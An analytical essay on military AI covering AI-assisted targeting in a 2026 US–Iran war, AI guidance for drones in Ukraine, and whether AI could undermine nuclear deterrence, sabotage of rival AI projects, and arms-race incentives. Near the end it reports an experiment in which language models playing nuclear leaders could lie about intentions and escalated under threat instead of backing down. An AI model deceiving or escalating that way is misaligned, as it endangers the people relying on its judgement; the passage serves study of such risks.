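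Cyber operations need the least preparation. A hacking unit can start using a new model within days, without waiting for factories to build equipment or brigades to retrain, so it could exploit most of a six-month lead. It would still need a way into the enemy's networks, and finding one can take much longer than installing the model.

A lead in AI models will matter much more for drones, artillery and command staffs if armies learn to adopt new models in weeks, or if export controls and automated research stretch the lead to several years. A short lead could also matter if the leading government is tempted to attack before its rival catches up. Horowitz notes that a rival's progress in AI is hard to observe, so that government could not be sure how much time it had.

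## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran show

Two recent wars come closest to testing these arguments. In Iran, the United States used AI to speed up an air campaign against a much weaker opponent. In Ukraine, two large armies have used AI mainly to make cheap drones harder to jam.

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces struck targets across the country and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The main air campaign lasted 39 days and ended with a ceasefire on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the truce collapsed in July. In early December the two countries were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil.

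### What the Maven Smart System does

American staffs used the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, to find targets in Iran and choose weapons to strike them. The data company Palantir is its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works, drawing partly on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

The system first collects data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search video from drones and satellites and draw boxes around possible targets, and an analyst checks the labels. The target then appears on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilians. When a user selects it, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and missiles by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result.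 According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, staff used to do this on eight or nine separate systems and moved each detection from one to the next by hand.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software cut the gathering time by 90%, an analyst would finish the same work nearly eight times as fast.

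Anthropic's Claude, a language model, lets analysts question Maven in ordinary English and searches thousands of detections for patterns. Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

The Pentagon was meanwhile in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said he could not easily switch on other models because connecting one to secret networks takes a lot of work. The Pentagon's plan to install new models within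 30 days of release therefore looks optimistic for secret networks, which matter most in a war.

### How much faster the strikes became

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the comparison. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the attack at twice the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026). If American forces could attack at half that scale in 2003, before Maven existed, Maven cannot account for most of the first day's strikes.

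The first day is also a poor measure of speed. Caine referred in his briefing to "hundreds of preplanned targets", and the United States had spent weeks assembling forces in the region. Planners with that much time can prepare a long target list without fast software.

The later pace is more informative, because by then staffs had to find new targets while Iran moved and hid its forces. CSIS estimated that the Americans were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor's *AI at war* (2026). Scharre, in Foreign Affairs, counts over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, which gives a daily average in the same range. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026) gives the same number from Central Command, but for targets struck, which would differ from the number of strikes if some targets needed several. In a Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's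 Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month, which would be about 430 a day.

CSIS cites larger multiples from an unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. The official account that Steckler cites gives the same factors, so both may come from the same person. These figures, too, describe how many targets a staff could process, not how many targets American forces struck.

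The most specific evidence comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is a hundredfold saving in staff, but it doesn't mean that targeting was a hundred times faster. An exercise also cannot show how well the software would work against an enemy who was fighting for survival and trying to deceive it.

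Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, claims that a system which cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, but his company sells such a system. Palantir and the Pentagon both declined to comment when Al-Monitor's reporters asked how Maven had performed in Iran, and the article says only that one can assume it played a central role. Testing the argument for speed requires comparing the time from detection to strike with and without Maven. NDTV writes that the kill chain used to take up to 72 hours and took a few hours in Iran, but it gives no source for either figure, and a few hours is far longer than the seconds Karp describes. Maven very probably made American staffs much more productive, but its effect on the number of strikes is uncertain.

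### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at over 170, most of them students. According to Al-Monitor, the school was in a building that had once been part of a military complex. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

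If those reports are right, better image recognition might not have helped. A satellite picture can show a building without showing that soldiers left it years ago and children now use it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. An AI that copies the existing procedure makes the same errors faster.

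A small staff working quickly has less time to check each target. If 20 people work a 12-hour shift on 1,000 targets, they have about 14 person-minutes for each, compared with 24 person-hours for a staff of 2,000. The real staffing in the Iran campaign is secret, so this example only illustrates the time pressure.

One terrible mistake does not show how often the system was wrong. At 13,000 strikes, an error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong targets. Independent evidence on accuracy comes from an earlier campaign in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that American strikes there caused more civilian harm after the military introduced early Maven tools, and found no sign that AI had reduced the harm. Those tools were older than the ones used in Iran, and the timing of the increase doesn't prove that they caused it.

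### What Iran did in return

Over the same 39 days, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, by Scharre's count, or about 56 missiles and 113 drones a day. These attacks killed seven American service members, hit several radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including five tankers used to refuel other planes in flight.

Many of the drones were Shaheds, propeller-driven weapons that fly to a set point and explode. CFR's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* points out that they are small, easy to hide and quick to launch. A crew that shows itself for only a few minutes leaves even a fast kill chain little time to find and strike it. In July, Cooper told Washington that his list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Iran was still attacking, and software that could process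 thousands of targets a day was no help with targets nobody had found.

American losses continued after the main campaign. By early December the United States had lost 69 large drones since the start of the war, according to *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*, a New York Times report by Swan, Schmitt and Bergman based on accounts from American officials. Of these, 51 were Reapers, about a quarter of the fleet. At more than $20 million each, the 69 drones cost at least $1.4 billion. The Pentagon's spokesman called most of the article's information inaccurate but did not say which parts.

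The defence used up expensive weapons quickly. In the first 16 days, the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors, worth about $5.8 billion at CFR's price of $3.4 million each. Lockheed Martin made about 600 in 2025, according to Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, so replacing them would take nearly three years at that rate.

The table compares the price of one interceptor with the roughly $35,000 price of the drone it destroys. The figures come from *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* and from CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*.

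| Interceptor | Price of one shot | Price compared with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times |
| Patriot | $3.4 million to $4 million | 97 to 114 times |
| THAAD | $12.7 million | 363 times |

These ratios make the defence look more wasteful than it was. Many Patriots were probably fired at ballistic missiles, which cost far more than Shaheds. The ratios also leave out the value of what an interceptor protects. If a drone has an even chance of destroying a $20 million aircraft, the expected loss is $10 million, so spending $4 million to prevent it makes sense. But a defender who does this every day eventually runs out of interceptors.

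These prices are also the best argument for a faster kill chain. Destroying a drone before launch saves the interceptor that would have been fired at it, and destroying a store of 50 Shaheds could save $170 million in Patriot interceptors. CFR cites this as one reason attacking Iran's launch capacity was such a high priority. AI that found a few more such stores would easily save more than it cost.

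### Who controls the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point, so ships cannot stay out of range of the Iranian coast. Iran laid fewer than 100 mines and supported them with drones and fast gunboats, according to Sherman's *The dual Iran-US blockade* (2026). Oil shipments fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Gulf News' *Weaponising Hormuz*. Iran could achieve this without sinking every tanker because it only had to make enough owners, crews and insurers afraid to use the strait.

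The June agreement was supposed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but Iran took it to mean that Iran alone would supervise traffic, as the Atlantic Council's *The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is a heavy blow* explains. After the truce collapsed, the United States blockaded Iranian ports again and began escorting ships out of the Gulf. In September negotiators discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026).

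By early December both governments claimed success. Central Command said its shipping lanes were free of mines and more than 4,000 commercial vessels had crossed under American protection "in recent months", according to The Times of Israel's *US destroys Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* (2026). If that means the five months since July, about 27 ships crossed a day, roughly a third of the daily 85 before the war. A ship-tracking site counted only 5.4 a day in late November, according to the International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*, but its count excludes ships that have switched off their transponders.

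The escorts do not make the passage safe. Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 ships under American protection in the second half of November, according to Swan and colleagues' sources. American aircraft were bombing missile sites along the strait almost every other day, but this had not slowed the attacks. VietnamPlus' *Xung đột tại Trung Đông* (2026) reports that the Turkish news agency Anadolu counted at least 150 attacks on merchant ships since February, with the most in October.

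The war is hurting Iran badly too. Its economy is under severe strain, and the blockade had stopped 163 ships by 3 December. Iranian officials admit in private that they cannot destroy American warships. But American intelligence reports show no sign that Iran's leaders intend to give in. According to Israeli assessments, many of them think they have the upper hand because American voters would not support another long campaign. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, partly because of the war. That month, the Pentagon put the war's cost at $48.3 billion.

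The United States has therefore not won control of the strait. Iran can endanger ships there but cannot use it freely itself. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him as supreme leader and still has to approve any concession.

### AI on drones in Ukraine

AI plays a smaller part in Ukraine, where forces use it mainly to deal with jamming. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers through a camera in the nose. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres of flight because the drone drops behind trees or hills, or the target carries a jammer.

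Terminal guidance covers this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the screen. Software follows the target's shape from one video frame to the next and steers the drone to keep the target in the centre of the picture, even if the pilot's screen goes blank. At 20 metres a second, the last 400 metres take 20 seconds. A truck moving at 10 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time, so a drone that flew straight on would miss it.

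Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British research institute RUSI, wrote the same year that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, which suggests that 20–40% of ordinary drones did reach them.

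The starting point decides whether the software is worth its price. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and AI raises the success rate to 75%:

| Success rate without AI | Cost per hit without AI | Most that AI can add to each drone's price before hits cost more |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (middle of Bondar's range) | $3,333 | $2,000 |
| 30% (middle of Watling and Reynolds' range) | $1,667 | $750 |

In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. The kits save money by Bondar's figures but not by Watling and Reynolds', though an army short of pilots might want them even if they don't save money.

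Few drones had such guidance. Bondar reported that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or one in 200, were AI-enhanced. Small drones cause up to 70% of casualties on some parts of the front, according to QOSHE's copy of *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay. People probably steered most of those drones all the way to the target. The success of drones in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence for the value of using cheap drones in large numbers, but much weaker evidence for the value of AI.

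When jamming blocks GPS, long-range drones can estimate their position from their speed and direction, but small errors add up. An error of 1% of the distance flown puts a drone 10 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres. Software can correct this by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures. Ukraine's security service said AI also helped in June 2025, when it smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bomber bases. Some of the drones that lost their signal finished the attack on their own. Ukraine claimed it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed.

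Ukraine also uses AI to select targets. Its defence ministry says that a system called Avengers finds 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone and camera footage. That count may be too high, because the ministry has an interest in reporting a large number and the same truck can appear in many videos. But Ukraine does have unusually good training data. The founder of OCHI, a system that collects drone video, told Reuters in late 2024 that it held two million hours of footage, four times the figure Steckler gives for Waymo. A state that has not fought a long war could not quickly get similar data, even with more money and chips.

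### Production and countermeasures

Ukraine and Russia build drones in numbers that few countries could match before the war. Ukraine made about two million in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia produced over 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Ukraine's top commander says Russia now makes 404 Shahed-type drones a day and wants to reach 1,000, according to Al Majalla. At that rate, Russia would build about 200 more of these drones in two days than Lockheed Martin built Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. The commander needs more air defences and so has a reason to stress the threat, but even half that rate would overwhelm a defence that relied on Patriots.

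Advances have rarely given an advantage for long. Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that six weeks later Russian jamming had cut this to 6%. Many Western drones also failed under jamming, according to *America's Drone Delusion*. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, helps explain the contest with the "Red Queen effect", named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

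Some drones avoid jamming without AI. In 2024 Russia began to use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, and Ukraine soon built its own. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. It limits the drone's range and can snag, but like terminal guidance it lets a drone reach its target despite jamming, and it needs no software that recognizes targets.

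Ukraine has also found a cheaper defence against Shaheds. Its companies build small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, so the defender can spend less than the attacker. The United States had several years to observe this, but according to CFR, it had no low-cost drone defences in service when it attacked Iran. After two years of war, Ukraine had also sunk 13 Russian ships with drone boats and anti-ship missiles. A drone boat costs about $300,000, while a warship can cost hundreds of millions.

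### Two readings of the record

Supporters of fast targeting can point to results in Iran. American and Israeli forces killed the supreme leader on the first day, and the United States had local control of the air within about 57 hours. On this reading, the software worked and the government misjudged what bombing could achieve. Steven Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that targeting systems generate as many targets as possible and do not assess whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His point is very close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement.

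It is hard to show that AI speed won the air campaign. The United States also controlled the skies over Iraq in 1991 and 2003, before Maven existed. Years of sanctions and the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 had also weakened Iran. The campaign would probably have succeeded with slower targeting, though it might have taken longer.

Scharre reads the war as a case of a weaker country denying victory to a much stronger one. The introduction to his interview in CNAS's *Paul Scharre* (2026) describes Iran as the side that appears to have come out ahead and compares it with Ukraine, which Russia expected to defeat easily. Events since July support his main point, as nine months of war had not reopened the strait or made Iran's leaders give in.

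Iran denied its attackers victory largely because of its location. A landlocked country with the same drones could have hit nearby bases, but it could not have cut off a fifth of the world's oil. Iran also suffered damage that few governments would accept. Ukraine is an odd example of a slower state because, although smaller and poorer than Russia, it has often adapted its weapons faster. Its survival therefore partly supports the view that speed matters.

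The number of Iranian attacks doesn't settle which reading is right. In the spring Iran launched an average of 113 drones a day, while in November American forces intercepted about a dozen a day over the strait. The two figures don't measure the same thing, but a fall that large could mean that American strikes had destroyed most of Iran's capacity to launch, or that Iran was holding back, since its officials say they do not want to restart an all-out war.

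The record shows an edge in battle that was not enough to win a war. Faster targeting added to the United States' already abundant ability to hit what it could find. Iran's hidden weapons and its willingness to endure the bombing limited what that ability could achieve.

### What neither war can test

No war has yet pitted a force with mature AI against one without AI. By the time of the war with Iran, American forces had used Maven for years but had only recently added language models. Iran has also invested in military AI, though it is unclear how much it used. Russia and Ukraine both have AI and copy each other, so their war is closer to a contest between equals.

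Outside help also makes the comparison harder. Israel fought alongside the United States, and Ukraine has relied on Western weapons, money and intelligence. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, an advocacy group's news summary, cites recent press reports of Russian and Chinese contributions to Iran's missiles and satellite reconnaissance. If Iran received good satellite pictures from China, it was not relying only on its own resources against American AI.

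The Pentagon could answer part of the question from its own records. Some units presumably received Maven or its newer features before others, so analysts could compare how long each unit took to strike a new target and how often it hit the wrong one. This comparison would separate the effect of the software from the effect of aircraft and bombs. It would not show whether faster strikes bring an enemy closer to surrender.

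Both wars are also poor guides to a war between the United States and China. In Ukraine, neither side controls the air, and thinly held lines stretch for more than 600 miles, conditions that suit short-range drones. *America's Drone Delusion* argues that aircraft, warships and long-range missiles would decide a war in the western Pacific. It notes that China, which has the world's largest drone industry, still gives priority to crewed aircraft and ships. Such a war would test AI speed against an opponent with its own satellites, nuclear weapons and fast kill chains.

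## Nuclear weapons and other options of a state that is falling behind

Neither Ukraine nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons when attacked. A state that can do so is much harder to defeat, even for an opponent with far better AI, because it can destroy the opponent's cities without first winning on the battlefield.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this point to argue against a US race to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and would have to remove a nuclear rival's credible threat of retaliation. They write that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city to do so.

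In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon explains why a weak state can make such a threat. Attackers once had to defeat an army before they could destroy the cities behind it, but nuclear missiles can fly over the army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet America's thousands of extra warheads do not make the North safe to invade. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, so nuclear weapons protect its survival and core territory better than a distant province or a disputed reef.

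### What a disarming strike would take

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, stop the order to fire them, or shoot them down after launch. It would probably need to do some of each.

Submarines are the hardest target. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines instead, but modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. In a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how AI could combine faint signs from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a wake on the surface. One weak sign might be noise, but several at the same place and time could justify sending an underwater drone to look.

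In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects more from satellites. He proposes large constellations that carry radar or lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. Lidar, he says, could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would detect a submarine only occasionally and that drones would have to follow it between sightings.

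A state can protect its missile submarines by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys, or by keeping the real ones in home waters, where it can hunt the enemy's drones. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a disarming strike fails if it misses even one submarine.

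Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. Satellites probably already collect more pictures than American analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting them. Faster sorting would shrink the area where a launcher could be by the time an attacker strikes. For example, a hypothetical launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite sees it, but only within about 79 square kilometres after five minutes. In unclassified models of a strike on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so it needs far fewer of them if its information is fresh. But doubling the launcher's speed would make the area four times as large, and the launcher's owner would not need AI to do it.

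*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that finding one launcher is much easier than tracking all of them at once. The state that owns them can add decoys and netting, and in a crisis it could shoot down the satellites tracking them, though that might start a war.

An attacker might disrupt command systems with software alone, and Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems. It could delay retaliation while other forces hunt for the weapons. But American nuclear command consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Rehearsing on the real network is even riskier than in other cyberattacks, because an enemy that noticed the test could mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. Fearon argues that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons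 before the enemy restored its communications.

Cutting off the capital may not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open if they concluded that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leaders appeared to be dead.

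Missile defence would have to stop whatever missiles were left. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that the leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. But a tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. In his example where defence has the advantage, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut.

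Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from two American rocket companies, which spend roughly 50% to 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all this work for free, their total costs would fall to between a third and a half of the present level. Production would also have to become much cheaper, and Pimpale expects it to because much of the price of specialized parts covers design and testing. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing.

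### How reliable the strike would have to be

In a hypothetical example, a state has 200 nuclear weapons that can reach the attacker, and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 200(1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
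|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker would need a 99.995% success rate against each weapon to be 99% sure of destroying them all. Missile defence lowers this requirement. If the attacker destroys 99% of the weapons on the ground and intercepts 90% of the rest, each weapon has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the same as in the 99.9% row.

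The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Suppose the 200 weapons are on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine. Two weapons still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 13% to 90%. If any submarine survives, at least 20 weapons are left.

A successful cyberattack could disable all of a state's nuclear weapons at once. If an attempt had an even chance of doing so, and the attacker would destroy each weapon with 99% probability if it failed, the chance of no retaliation would be 57%. But the attacker's weapons can share a flaw too. If there is a one in ten chance that its tracking software has mistaken decoys for launchers across the whole country, a strike that destroys each weapon with 99.99% probability when the software works would succeed completely only 88% of the time. A software failure could leave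 most of the arsenal intact.

No attacker could measure these probabilities beforehand. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust a system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's weapons were. Even a small chance that one weapon survives could deter the attempt, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*

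These arguments are strong as long as the defender has time to respond. Submarine crews can change their patrols quickly, but building new submarines takes years. Lalwani concedes that very rapid progress in AI could change this assessment. Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage is most likely when progress is that rapid.

### Sabotaging the rival's AI

A government that no longer trusts its deterrent can build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale expects this to work until cheap AI engineering lets the leading state add interceptors for less than the lagging state spends on missiles. The lagging state might therefore prefer to stop its rival's AI from becoming that capable.

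In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose to build deterrence on this threat, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly spoiling the training of a model and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them, and say clearly how they would escalate.

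In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates how likely a lagging state is to make the leader back down, with China as the lagging state. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and raising each by ten percentage points would lift the result to 39%.

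China would also have to recognize the danger in time. If AI improved from human level to superintelligence within weeks, a Chinese attack might come too late. If the improvement took decades, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. But many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and spies can discover what a laboratory is doing more easily than what its work will make possible. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader with a large advantage has already trained the AI it needs.

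China would have no obvious point at which to strike, since an American company could enlarge its training runs a little at a time. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian aircraft, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. China could also start with small cyberattacks and leave time to negotiate before escalating.

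The attacks could fail if the United States moved its data centres underground or spread training across many sites. They could also start the war that China wanted to avoid. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

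Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of such attacks will keep the peace, whereas Katzke and Futerman treat the attacks as a danger of racing. They think a lagging state might choose a limited strike, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no rival to race against. It could also try to hide the project, which is unlikely to work because the project would use so much electricity and so many chips. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Better security could stop rivals from stealing the models and erasing the lead, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

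### Nuclear threats and automated decisions

A state with weakening conventional forces can rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons. It might threaten to use them earlier in a war, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Launch on warning defeats a disarming strike if the sensors are right. But a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and Pimpale notes that one launched from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Leaders would have only a few minutes to judge whether an alarm was real, and AI-assisted hacking could make them doubt their sensors.

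Letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would save time and might make a threat more believable, because a frightened leader could not back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental research that found nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

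Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, also tested how AI models behave in such crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose an action, with options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it.

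The models often escalated in response to threats rather than complying. None chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but three quarters of its games with one. A government could therefore test a model in one kind of crisis and get very different behaviour in another. These were general-purpose models playing a game, so Payne's results are weak evidence about a system built for nuclear command. But they give governments reason to be careful about assuming that such a system would stop escalating at the right point.

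### Alliances and agreements

A lagging state can instead ally with a leader. It may gain access to better AI, satellite intelligence and the protection of the leader's nuclear weapons. The leader's bloc gains the ally's economic output, which matters because Tom Davidson calculates that only a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else. But a promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally is less believable than a promise to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because the protector would be risking its own cities for another country. The weaker partner would also depend on models and chips that the leader could withhold during a dispute.

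Rivals could also agree not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think two rivals would both prefer this if each could trust the other. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. The country that races alone scores only 2 because it risks war, losing control of its AI and, in a democracy, a takeover by the few people who control the system.

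Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above 11%. This threshold depends on the value of racing while the rival holds back, which is 2 here. If that value were 9, *q* would have to be above 50%, and if it were more than 10, racing would always be better. Aschenbrenner, who is optimistic about controlling superintelligence, would presumably choose a high value. Pimpale adds that a leading state has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the lagging state.

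### How a false belief can start a war

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone knows whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter in the Perry World House collection, therefore argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual rate of progress.

Suppose a government believes it would lose its independence if a rival's AI project gave the rival a decisive advantage. It rates that loss at 100 and the expected harm from attacking the project, including the risk of nuclear war, at 20. It also thinks an attack would halve the probability that the rival gains the advantage. If that probability is *q* without an attack, attacking prevents an expected loss of 50*q*. The government attacks if it believes that *q* is above 40%, even if the true probability is zero.

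If the government trusted its second-strike capability, it might expect to lose only 30 from a rival's superintelligence. An attack could prevent a loss of 15 at most, so it would never justify losing 20. Submarines that can survive a first strike therefore reduce both the temptation to attack early and the danger of being disarmed.

Fear can also make an ordinary crisis more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the mere impression that an enemy can find a state's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. A state that believed its weapons could be found might fire first to avoid losing them. Fearon thinks a planned first strike in peacetime is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Defensive preparations could add to the fear. If the United States moved its data centres underground to protect them from sabotage, China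 might conclude that the United States was about to race ahead.

Weisiger expects the pursuit of military AI to be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. This condition is not very reassuring, because American politicians and technology executives regularly say that whoever wins the AI race will dominate. Rendall and colleagues think it offers some protection that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, but this protection would weaken as AI improved.

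In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is of doubtful value. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, and that the world will become much more dangerous no matter who wins if it does not.

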